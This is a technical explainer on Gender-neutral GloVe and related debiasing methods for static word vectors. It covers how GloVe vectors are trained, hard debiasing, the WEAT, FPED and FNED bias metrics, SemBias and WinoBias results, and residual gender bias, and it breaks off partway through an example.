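# Gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe) and whether debiased word vectors make text classifiers fairer

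## Word vectors, gender associations and measures of classifier bias

Gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), published in 2018, is a method for training word vectors that keeps gender information in one reserved coordinate and out of the rest. A word vector, or static embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word and stays the same in every sentence. Classifiers, which are programs that assign each text to a category, can take these vectors as input in place of the words. A filter for abusive posts is one example. Vectors learned from ordinary text pick up gender stereotypes along with meaning, and GN-GloVe is one of several "debiasing" methods meant to remove the stereotypes. The hope is that a classifier using debiased vectors will treat men and women more equally. Most experiments that test this used a different method, hard debiasing, which edits vectors after training instead of changing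 the training.

### How a word vector is learned

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, starts by counting how often each word in a large body of text occurs within a few words of each other word (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014, *GloVe*). In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe on recent text, using a window of ten words on either side.

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j appears near word i. Dividing it by the count of all words near i gives the probability that a neighbour of i is j. The ratios of these probabilities are more informative about meaning than the probabilities themselves. In the 2014 data, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio for "gas" was 0.085. The ratio was closer to 1 for "water" (1.36), which is related to both ice and steam, and for "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither.

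Training builds vectors that reproduce these ratios. Each word i has a vector wᵢ, a second vector w̃ᵢ for its role as a neighbour, and two single numbers, bᵢ and b̃ᵢ, that absorb how common the word is. The target for every pair of words is

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

where the dot means: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Since the difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" ends up encoding the ratios above. The training procedure minimises the total squared error over all pairs:

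J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The weight f keeps rare, noisy pairs from counting too much. It equals (X/100)^(3/4) for counts X below 100 and 1 for higher counts, so a pair seen once has a weight of about 0.03 and a pair seen ten times about 0.18. Pairs that never occur are left out. GN-GloVe keeps this objective and adds two terms about gender.

The experiments on classifiers also use word2vec and fastText. Word2vec slides a window over the text and adjusts each word's vector to predict the words around it. FastText does much the same but builds a word's vector from vectors for fragments of its spelling.

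### Why "nurse" lies nearer "she" than "he"

The usual measure of closeness between two word vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If all vectors have length 1, as in most work on debiasing, the cosine is the dot product.

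Two words get similar vectors when they occur near similar words, whether or not they often occur near each other, because the cost function fits a word's counts with all its neighbours at once. If "nurse" and "she" both occur near "mother", "maternity" and "her", their vectors become more similar. Counting how often two words occur together can mislead. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since people tend to mention what they find unusual, so direct counts would make nursing look like a male job.

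Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News text. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protege. GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl ranked occupations in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two sets, so the pattern is not specific to one algorithm or corpus. The occupations' positions also correlated at 0.51 with American crowd workers' judgements of how stereotyped each occupation was.

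### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a single direction in the vector space that separates the genders, so that they could measure how far a word leans towards one of them. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a first estimate, but any one pair is noisy because words can have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. The researchers therefore took ten pairs, among them she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and computed the direction that best accounts for the ten differences (their first principal component). This gender direction, g, is a vector of length 1, and it explained most of the variation in the differences.

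The projection of a word w on g is the dot product w · g. With g pointing from "he" towards "she", a positive projection means the word leans female and a negative one means it leans male. Any vector then splits into two parts:

w = (w · g) g + w⊥

The first part lies along the gender direction, and w⊥ is the rest of the vector. The first part is small for most words. The average absolute cosine with g was 0.08 across 327 occupation words in the news vectors.

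### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the gender direction to edit vectors that had already been trained. Their procedure requires a list of words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" or "businesswoman", and treats every other word as neutral. They picked 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, then trained a simple classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words from a vocabulary of three million.

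The first step, neutralise, removes the gender component from each neutral word and stretches what is left back to length 1:

w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The second step, equalise, works on gendered pairs such as "he" and "she". Let μ be the average of the two vectors and ν the part of μ at right angles to g. Both words receive ν as their non-gender part, and they receive gender parts of equal size and opposite sign, just large enough to bring each vector to length 1:

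w_new = ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

A two-dimensional case shows the effect. Let the first coordinate be gender, with female positive, and the second stand for all other meaning. Suppose "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "she" is (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is (−0.28, 0.96). The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.96, and with "he" 0.60. Neutralising "nurse" deletes the 0.6 and rescales the rest, which gives (0, 1). For the pair, the average is (0.26, 0.78), so ν is (0, 0.78), and √(1 − 0.78²) is about 0.63. "She" becomes (0.63, 0.78) and "he" becomes (−0.63, 0.78). The cosine of "nurse" with each is now 0.78. (With only two coordinates every neutral word collapses onto the same axis. Real vectors have a few hundred, and neutralising removes just one direction among them.)

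After the news vectors were edited, the share of automatically generated she–he analogies that most crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "nurse", and the edited ones with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested only the vectors themselves and did not train a classifier on them.

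Hard debiasing deliberately keeps "he" and "she" gendered, so that "she" still relates to "queen" as "he" does to "king". In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) also tried a stricter version, strong debiasing, which treats the whole vocabulary as neutral. The two words of an equalised pair then share one vector, so a classifier cannot distinguish "he" from "she".

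Both versions modify existing word vectors. The review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with gender-neutral training such as GN-GloVe, which starts again from the original text and therefore takes more computation.

### How vectors enter a classifier

The first layer of a text classifier is usually a look-up table that replaces each word with its vector. The simplest classifiers then average a text's vectors and feed the average to a standard statistical model. Others feed the vectors in sequence to a neural network, which can take word order into account. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built one classifier of each kind from fastText vectors to predict people's occupations from their online biographies.

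An engineer who starts from ready-made vectors can freeze them, so that training changes only the later layers, or let training adjust them too. Frozen vectors stay exactly as the debiasing method left them, but if the vectors are trainable and the training posts link the word "woman" with abuse, training can restore that link. When debiasing fails with trainable vectors, it is therefore hard to tell whether the method did too little or training undid it.

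Prost and colleagues kept their vectors fixed during training. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) did the same when they trained hate-speech detectors for English and Spanish in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) used ready-made vectors as the starting values of the first layer but do not state whether training then changed them.

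Most strong classifiers today are built on language models, which compute a new vector for each word from the sentence around it. Bartl and Leavy's *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* reports that static vectors such as word2vec and GloVe are still used in industry where speed and memory matter. Carlson and colleagues say they are also used for languages with little available text and in interpretability research. They thought demand was large enough to justify a new set of English GloVe vectors; the 2014 set had no entry for "covid".

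### Measuring bias in the vectors

Researchers measure gender bias with intrinsic metrics, which are computed from the word vectors alone, and extrinsic metrics, which are computed from the errors of a system that uses the vectors. Intrinsic scores take much less work to compute because they require no classifier or labelled posts, but researchers dispute whether they predict anything about classifiers. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), which concerns language models, notes that an intrinsic score can change while a system's behaviour does not.

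The most common intrinsic metric is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. They ran WEAT on GloVe vectors trained on web text and found the same biases that the psychological test finds in people.

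WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For gender, X might hold words about mathematics and Y words about the arts, with male words in A and female words in B. The association of a single word w is its average cosine with the male words minus its average cosine with the female words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

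The effect size compares the two target sets and divides by the spread of the scores:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A value of zero means that mathematics and the arts lean equally towards the male words, and a positive value means that mathematics leans further towards them. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues repeatedly reshuffled the target words between X and Y and checked how often a random split produced a difference at least as large.

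If we add "engineer" at (−0.6, 0.8) to the two-dimensional example and use only "he" and "she" as attribute words, s is 0.94 for "engineer" and −0.36 for "nurse" before hard debiasing, a difference of 1.30. Afterwards s is zero for both, as it would be for any neutral word, because equalising makes "he" and "she" equally similar to every neutral word. A WEAT difference near zero on hard-debiased vectors is therefore almost guaranteed when the attribute words come from the equalised pairs, so it is weak evidence that the vectors no longer encode gender.

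The WEAT effect size divides the raw association by the standard deviation, so it can hold steady when debiasing shrinks both. When Bartl and Leavy hard-debiased word2vec vectors, the raw association of mathematics and the arts with gender fell from 0.26 to about zero, but the effect size rose from 1.37 to 1.42. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that WEAT is also sensitive to word frequency and to the choice of word lists, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that it systematically overestimates bias.

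### Measuring bias in the classifier

An abuse classifier gives each post a score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to flag the post as abusive. A false positive is a harmless post that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless posts it flags. A false negative is an abusive post that it misses, and the false negative rate is the share of abusive posts it misses.

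The two errors harm different people. A false positive can harm the writer of a harmless post by causing it to be taken down. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the classifiers had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Park and colleagues report the same fault for gender. A classifier trained on an existing collection of tweets classified "You are a good woman" as sexist.

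When a toxicity classifier produces a false negative, an abusive comment stays up and can harm its target. In an example from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 for toxicity, "I hate Katy Perry" 0.80, "I hate Taylor Swift" 0.74 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. With a threshold of 0.75, the last two would stay up. Four celebrities are too few to support a conclusion about women in general, but the example shows how a small difference in scores can determine who is protected.

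The harm a biased classifier does also depends on how a website uses its decisions. Dixon and colleagues therefore separate unintended bias, a property of the classifier, from unfairness, which arises in use. Suppose a classifier tends to flag comments containing the word "gay". A site that deletes flagged comments would silence the people who write them. If the site instead moves flagged comments to the front of a queue for human review, they may appear sooner than others.

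One extrinsic metric, the TPR gap, compares how well a classifier finds true cases in each group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, or one minus the false negative rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues computed it for each occupation and gender and subtracted:

gap for women = TPR for women − TPR for men

If a classifier recognises 70% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones, the gap for women is −0.10. Such a gap can worsen an existing imbalance. Out of 100 surgeons, 20 of them women, this classifier would find 14 women and 64 men, so the women's share would drop from 20% to 18%. Prost and colleagues averaged the absolute value of the gap over all occupations, which gives one number per classifier but doesn't show which gender is at a disadvantage.

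For abuse classifiers the standard pair of metrics comes from Dixon and colleagues. The false positive equality difference (FPED) measures how far each group's false positive rate lies from the overall rate and adds up the distances. The false negative equality difference (FNED) does the same for false negatives:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the overall rates, FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates for group t, and the sums run over all groups. Dixon and colleagues defined the groups by identity terms and filled sentence templates such as "I am a ..." with each term. Park and colleagues used only two groups, male and female, and generated 576 pairs of sentences that differ only in the gendered word, such as "He is happy" and "She is happy".

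Suppose a classifier flags 20% of harmless sentences overall, 12% of those that mention men and 28% of those that mention women. Then

FPED = |0.20 − 0.12| + |0.20 − 0.28| = 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16

When two groups make up the whole test set, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so FPED is the difference between them, here 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16. Each additional group adds another difference to the sum, so a score over dozens of identity terms is not comparable with a score over two genders.

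Neither metric shows which group has the higher error rate, so swapping the figures for men and women in the example would give 0.16 again. The metrics also don't measure accuracy. A classifier that flags every post has a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0 for everyone, which gives it a perfect score of zero on both. Dixon and colleagues and Park and colleagues therefore also report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Because FPED and FNED change with the threshold, both teams use the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

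## How GN-GloVe is trained and what its authors measured

In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) designed GN-GloVe to avoid two drawbacks of hard debiasing. Hard debiasing relies on a classifier to extend its list of gendered words, so the classifier's mistakes affect the vectors. It also deletes gender information that people working in medicine or the social sciences may need. GN-GloVe users can keep or delete the coordinate that holds gender information.

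Some evidence supports the worry about the classifier. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of classifier on 704 words, half of them gendered. It recognised only 59% of the gendered words, so hard debiasing would treat the rest as neutral.

### One reserved coordinate and three word lists

GN-GloVe divides each word vector into two parts:

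w = [w(a); w(g)]

The gender coordinate, w(g), is the last number in the vector, and the neutral part, w(a), is everything before it. Zhao and colleagues used one coordinate for gender, though the method allows more. Their released vectors have 300 coordinates, so the neutral part has 299.

Training also requires three word lists: words that are male by definition, such as "father" and "waiter"; words that are female by definition, such as "mother" and "waitress"; and neutral words, which are all the others. Zhao and colleagues sorted the vocabulary using the definitions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) reused the two gendered lists in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* and report that each has 223 words, out of a vocabulary of 322,636.

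GN-GloVe takes fixed lists of gendered words as input and counts every unlisted word as neutral, so it also neutralises any gendered word missing from the lists. This is why it needs no separate classifier to find neutral words. Zhao and colleagues write that it identifies these words while it learns the vectors, but their formulas contain no step that does so.

### The training objective

Training minimises the sum of three terms:

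J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe cost, applied to the whole vector, including w(g). J_D pushes male and female words apart in w(g), and J_E penalises neutral words for any gender component in w(a). Zhao and colleagues weighted both added terms at 0.8 and found in preliminary tests that the exact values mattered little.

They tried two versions of J_D. The L1 version, which they used unless they state otherwise, adds up w(g) over all male words and over all female words and takes the distance between the two totals, with a minus sign:

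J_D = −|Σ w(g) over male words − Σ w(g) over female words|

Because training minimises J, the minus sign means that training increases the distance. The formula does not fix which end of the scale is male. The group with the higher total moves up and the other moves down.

The L2 version gives each word a target, 1 for male words and −1 for female words, and adds up the squared distances from the targets:

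J_D = Σ (1 − w(g))² over male words + Σ (−1 − w(g))² over female words

On its own, the L1 version of J_D has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the two totals move apart. Zhao and colleagues keep every coordinate between −1 and 1 during training "to avoid numerical difficulty", which also stops J_D from falling without limit. Coordinates in the finished vectors can range from −2 to 2 because each vector is the sum of a word's own vector and its vector as a neighbour, as in the original GloVe program.

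J_E needs a gender direction inside the neutral part, here called v. For a set of pairs such as "he" and "she", the program subtracts the female word's neutral part from the male word's and averages the differences:

v = mean of (w(a) of the male word − w(a) of the female word) over the pairs

J_E = Σ (v · w(a))² over neutral words

J_E is zero when every neutral word's vector is at right angles to v. Hard debiasing achieves this exactly by deleting each neutral word's component along v. GN-GloVe instead minimizes J_E together with J_G, so if shifting "nurse" along v helps reproduce the word counts, training produces a compromise that keeps part of the gender component.

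The direction v changes as the vectors change. The program re-estimates v at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data) and treats it as a constant until the next. Zhao and colleagues did this to save computation, but it also means that J_E moves only the neutral words. If training could adjust v too, it could lower J_E by making "he" and "she" alike in w(a), which would shrink v towards zero.

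### One update by hand

Gradient descent is the standard way to minimise such a loss. It changes each number by the slope of the loss times a small learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss. The example below uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 and ignores J_G.

Take a male word from the list, with w(g) = 0.20, and suppose that the male total is the higher one. Under the L1 version, raising w(g) lowers J_D by the same amount, so the slope is −1 and the step is

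0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04

The word moves to 0.24. The step is the same size at every position, so a word that starts at zero reaches the clamp after 25 steps. Under the L2 version, the slope at 0.20 is −2 × (1 − 0.20) = −1.6, which gives a step of 0.064. At 0.90 the step is 0.008, because the slope gets closer to zero as the word nears its target.

Now take a neutral word with w(a) = (0.5, 0.3) and a gender direction v = (0.6, 0):

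v · w(a) = 0.30

slope of J_E = 2 × 0.30 × (0.6, 0) = (0.36, 0)

step = 0.05 × 0.8 × (0.36, 0) = (0.0144, 0)

new w(a) = (0.5 − 0.0144, 0.3) = (0.4856, 0.3)

Each step changes only the part along v, the gender component, and removes about 2.9% of it. Halving that component takes about 24 steps if v stays the same. The size of the step is proportional to the square of the length of v, so with v = (0.3, 0) the step would be 0.0036, a quarter as large. J_E therefore has less effect as male and female words become more alike in the neutral part of their vectors.

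### What the objective leaves free

The objective allows "he" and "she" to differ in the neutral part, w(a). This is a deduction from the formulas, and Zhao and colleagues do not report it. J_E covers only neutral words and J_D covers only w(g), so neither term brings gendered words together in w(a). If "he" has the neutral part (0.8, 0.2) and "she" has (0.2, 0.2), then v is (0.6, 0). A neutral word at (0, 0.3) adds nothing to J_E, although "he" and "she" are 0.6 apart. A system that receives only w(a) could distinguish them. J_E even depends on such a difference, because v would be zero and the term would have no effect if the gendered pairs had identical neutral parts.

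The objective also lets stereotypes settle in w(g), because neither added term restricts the gender coordinate of neutral words. J_G can push them there. The dot product that J_G fits to the counts has two parts:

w · w̃ = w(a) · w̃(a) + w(g) w̃(g)

If "he" and "she", as neighbours, have gender coordinates of 1 and −1, and "doctor" has w(g) = 0.3, then the second part is 0.3 with "he" and −0.3 with "she". GloVe fits the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, so this difference of 0.6 can account for "doctor" occurring e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as often near "he" as near "she", once the bias terms have absorbed how common the two pronouns are. J_E penalizes storing that fact along v in the neutral part but adds no penalty for storing it in w(g).

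Zhao and colleagues plotted the gender coordinate, w(g), of occupation words and found "waiter" and "waitress" far apart, as intended, but "doctor" and "housekeeper" also leaned to different genders. They describe w(g) as holding both definitional and stereotypical associations, so "doctor" is not neutral in the full GN-GloVe vector. Even the neutral part has only one direction removed, and in *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that a classifier could still recover most neutral words' former gender leanings from GN-GloVe vectors.

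### Gender leanings of occupation words

Zhao and colleagues compared GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe and with hard-debiased GloVe, all trained on a 2017 copy of English Wikipedia. They first projected the vectors for occupation words onto the direction from "he" to "she" to measure how far they lean towards either gender. The average size of the projection was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe (35% lower) and 0.019 for the hard-debiased vectors (76% lower).

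Hard debiasing has an advantage on this test because it deletes the component that the test measures, while GN-GloVe only penalises it. The 0.019 that remains after hard debiasing presumably comes from occupation words that the procedure did not treat as neutral. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether GN-GloVe's figure of 0.052 refers to the full vector, which includes the stereotypes stored in w(g), or only to w(a). Their plot of individual occupations uses w(a), and most words in it are closer to zero than in GloVe.

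They argued that a low projection is not enough, because useful vectors should also separate words gendered by definition from words gendered only by stereotype.

### SemBias

To test this, Zhao and colleagues built a data set called SemBias. Each of its 440 items contains four word pairs. One pair differs in gender by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", and one by stereotype, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The other two, such as "dog" and "cat" or "cup" and "lid", have related meanings but no gender relation. For each pair (a, b), the test computes

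cos(he − she, a − b)

and picks the pair with the highest value. Good vectors should pick the definition pair. The items combine 22 definition pairs with 20 stereotype pairs. Two of the 22 definition pairs were absent from the lists used in training, and the 40 items that contain them form a separate subset.

| Vectors | Definition pair, all 440 items | Stereotype pair, all 440 items | Definition pair, 40 unseen items | Stereotype pair, 40 unseen items |
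|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 20% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 84.1% | 6.4% | 25% | 27.5% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 1.4% | 75% | 15% |

GN-GloVe did best in every column, but the 97.7% overstates what it learned. It got 430 of the 440 items right, including 30 of the 40 (75%) whose pairs were not in its training data. It therefore made no errors on the 400 items with training pairs.

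The perfect score on the training pairs follows almost directly from J_D, so it mainly confirms that training did what J_D specifies. That term pushes "he" and "she" to opposite ends of w(g) and does the same with "waiter" and "waitress", so the two differences share a large component. If, for example, each pair differs by 4 in w(g), the maximum, and by 3 in the neutral part, in unrelated directions, the cosine between the two differences is 16 / 25 = 0.64. If "doctor" and "nurse" differ by 0.5 in w(g) and by 3 in another unrelated direction of the neutral part, the cosine between their difference and "he" minus "she" is about 0.13.

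The unseen pairs are a fairer test, though a small one, because the 40 items combine only two definition pairs with the same 20 stereotype pairs. The stereotype pair was selected in six items with GN-GloVe and in eight with GloVe. Kaneko and Bollegala concluded that GN-GloVe does not generalise well to this subset.

Hard-debiased GloVe picked the right pair in only ten of the 40 unseen items, as expected from random choice among four pairs. That would make sense if its classifier had missed those gendered words and the procedure had neutralised them. Its stereotype score is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues give 27.5% for stereotype pairs and 47.5% for unrelated pairs, but Kaneko and Bollegala reverse these figures. They also reverse the corresponding figures for the full set, 6.4% and 9.5%, which Kumar and colleagues give in Zhao's order. The share of definition pairs is the same in all three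 papers.

### Word similarity and analogies

Changing the training objective might make the vectors worse for ordinary use, so Zhao and colleagues ran standard quality tests. One was an analogy test, with questions of the form "A is to B as C is to ...". GN-GloVe scored about two points lower than GloVe on two sets of these questions. Its L1 version scored 68.9% on the Google set, against 70.8% for GloVe, and 43.7% on the Microsoft set, against 45.8%. Hard debiasing left GloVe's scores unchanged.

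Similarity tests compare the cosine between two words' vectors with human ratings of how alike the words are, and the score is the rank correlation times 100. The L1 version of GN-GloVe beat GloVe on five of six data sets. Its largest gain was on rare words, from 37.3 to 40.0, and its one loss was on a set of only 65 word pairs, from 75.3 to 74.1. The L2 version beat GloVe on all six and differed little from the L1 version overall.

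Human ratings can contain gender stereotypes, so a higher similarity score is not always better. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that people rated "sexy" as closer to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy". They balanced six data sets by adding the opposite-gender version of each gendered pair with the same rating, so a set with "baby" and "mother" also got "baby" and "father". GN-GloVe still outscored GloVe on five of the six balanced sets, including 40.1 to 37.5 on rare words. In their own tests, Kumar and colleagues also found slightly lower analogy scores and mostly higher similarity scores for GN-GloVe.

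It is unclear why the similarity scores rose. GN-GloVe differs from the baseline in its two gender terms and its clamp, and the clamp could change the vectors in ways unrelated to gender. Zhao and colleagues did not train a clamped GloVe without the gender terms, so their results cannot separate the effects of the clamp and the gender terms.

### Coreference resolution

Zhao and colleagues tested GN-GloVe in one working system, a coreference resolution program. Such a program decides which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing, for example whether "he" means the doctor or the patient. They trained a 2017 neural network once with each set of vectors on OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated texts, and tested each version for gender bias on WinoBias.

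WinoBias comes from a team that partly overlaps with GN-GloVe's. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) wrote 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations and used American labour statistics to decide which gender dominates each one. Women made up 2% of carpenters, for instance, and 95% of secretaries. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", the pronoun refers to the CEO and fits the stereotype. Changing "he" to "she" contradicts the stereotype. The correct answer never depends on the pronoun's gender, so an unbiased system should do equally well on both versions.

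That sentence is of Type 1, where only knowledge of the world settles whom the pronoun refers to. In Type 2 sentences, grammar also helps. In the invented example "The nurse found the mechanic and thanked him for the repair", "him" cannot refer to the nurse. Results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of true links that it finds. The measure of bias is the F1 score on sentences that agree with the stereotype minus the score on sentences that contradict it.

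On Type 1 sentences, the coreference system with GloVe scored 76.2 when the sentence agreed with the stereotype and 46.0 when it did not, a gap of 30.2 points. The full GN-GloVe vector reduced the gap to 20.5, and the neutral part alone reduced it to 16.1. Hard-debiased GloVe had a slightly smaller gap, at 15.7. Ordinary performance hardly changed, with scores on the OntoNotes test set ranging from 65.9 to 66.5. In the authors' own tests, hard debiasing, the simpler method, therefore did better than GN-GloVe on both the projection of occupation words and the coreference gap.

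The methods ranked differently in later experiments. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, trained the same type of 2017 coreference system with the GN-GloVe vectors that Zhao's team had released. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, used a newer system that also takes vectors from a language model, but debiased only the static vectors.

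| Gap on WinoBias (F1 points) | Zhao and colleagues, Type 1 | Wang and colleagues, Type 1 | Wang and colleagues, Type 2 | Dawkins, newer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 30.2 | 29.0 | 15.2 | 29.0 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 15.7 | 19.7 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| GN-GloVe, full vector | 20.5 | 12.0 | 6.9 | not tested |
| GN-GloVe, w(a) only | 16.1 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 2.3 |

In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, GN-GloVe had a clearly smaller gap than hard debiasing on Type 1 sentences, while hard debiasing still did better on Type 2. The Type 1 gap for the full GN-GloVe vector fell from 20.5 in the GN-GloVe paper to 12.0 in the rerun. The vectors were the same, so the difference must come from how the coreference system was trained or tested. Neither paper reports repeated runs, so a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better. Both methods shrink the gap considerably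 in every column. Kumar and colleagues also list figures for GloVe, hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, but they copied them from the GN-GloVe paper, so their table is not a further replication.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the coreference system's training texts rather than the vectors. In OntoNotes, more than 80% of the entities introduced by a gendered pronoun are male. In the WinoBias paper, Zhao and colleagues tested the two sources separately. Their original system had a Type 1 gap of 26.6 on the development half of WinoBias, and replacing people's names in the training texts with placeholders reduced it to 21.3. Adding hard-debiased vectors reduced it to 7.9. When they kept the original vectors and instead added copies of the training texts with male and female words exchanged (gender swapping), the gap was 5.9. With both changes, it was 1.1. They did not test GN-GloVe in this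 experiment, but the result suggests that no set of vectors would remove the whole gap while the training texts remain unbalanced.

The sentences in WinoBias are also deliberately difficult. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes texts, their neural system's score dropped only from 66.4 to 65.9. They concluded that systems often don't rely on gender stereotypes when a text offers enough other clues. A large gap on WinoBias therefore indicates how a system behaves when it is close to guessing, but is weak evidence of how often the bias would affect everyday text.

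Dawkins tested for a less visible kind of bias, using sentences that contain no gendered words. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse, which fits the stereotypes that nurses are women and that people describe women by their looks. Swapping "doctor" and "nurse" produces a sentence that doesn't fit these stereotypes. With GloVe, the system was 17.4 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit the stereotypes. Using the neutral part, w(a), didn't reduce this gap, which was 18.3 points, even though it had nearly closed the gap on WinoBias. Hard debiasing reduced the gap only slightly, to 14.3 points.

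This result fits the objective, because J_E moves neutral words away from one gender direction but does not separate "nurse" from "beautiful" if the two words are close for other reasons. Combining w(a) with gender swapping in the training texts cut the difference to 2.4 points and raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 70.9%. With hard-debiased vectors, the same swapping increased the difference to 27.0 points, so the combination does not work reliably for every kind of debiased vector. On WinoBias, swapping made the w(a) system do 7 points better on sentences that contradict the stereotype.

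Coreference was the only task on which Zhao and colleagues tested a system that uses GN-GloVe vectors. They motivated their work with programs that filter CVs, recommend jobs or rank search results, but they did not test any of these. A coreference system needs gender information to link "he" and "she" to names and to words like "waitress". A text classifier that filters abusive posts usually has no legitimate use for that information, so the case for deleting the gender coordinate is stronger there.

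### Keeping or deleting the gender coordinate

GN-GloVe reserves the last number of each vector, w(g), for gender, so a user can remove it without retraining. This is impossible with GloVe, which spreads gender information over many coordinates. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues' public code page, *gn_glove*, provides the complete vectors, so anyone who uses the file unchanged gets the stereotypes in w(g) along with the neutral part. The page also offers a second set of vectors, trained on a billion-word corpus.

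Deleting the coordinate w(g) lowered the coreference gap in each direct comparison. On Type 1 sentences, the gap fell by 4.4 points in the original paper and by 1.8 in the rerun by Wang and colleagues. On Type 2 sentences, it fell by 0.2. If "he" and "she" had identical static vectors without w(g), the coreference system could not have used those vectors to tell them apart, and the gap would probably have changed more. The small effect is consistent with the deduction that gendered words still differ in w(a), but does not prove it, because the system can also use a word's spelling.

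The loss in quality was negligible. Wang and colleagues found identical analogy scores with and without the gender coordinate w(g), 68.9% on the Google questions and 51.9% on the Microsoft questions. When they tested how well the vectors sorted words into categories such as foods and animals, deleting w(g) improved the result on two data sets, worsened it on one and left it the same on another. The coreference score on OntoNotes fell by 0.3 points in the original paper and rose by 0.3 in the rerun.

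Deleting w(g) did not consistently reduce the vectors' bias on the Word Embedding Association Test either. Wang and colleagues used men's and women's names as the attribute words. The effect size for career against family words fell from 1.82 to 1.76, for science against the arts it stayed at 1.02, and for mathematics against the arts it rose from 1.21 to 1.43. These associations must therefore lie largely in the 299 coordinates that GN-GloVe treats as neutral.

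## Gender information that remains in debiased vectors

Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe both target a single gender direction. A typical vector has 300 coordinates, so both methods leave nearly everything else about a word in place, including its closeness to other words with the same stereotype. If "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", anyone who knows that "receptionist" leans female can guess that "nurse" does too. Residual bias refers to gender associations that a person or program can still recover from debiased vectors.

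### Why deleting one direction changes so little

In this invented example, each vector has a gender coordinate, with female positive, followed by two coordinates for all other meaning:

nurse = (0.3, 0.8, 0.1)

receptionist = (0.3, 0.7, 0.2)

captain = (−0.3, 0.1, 0.8)

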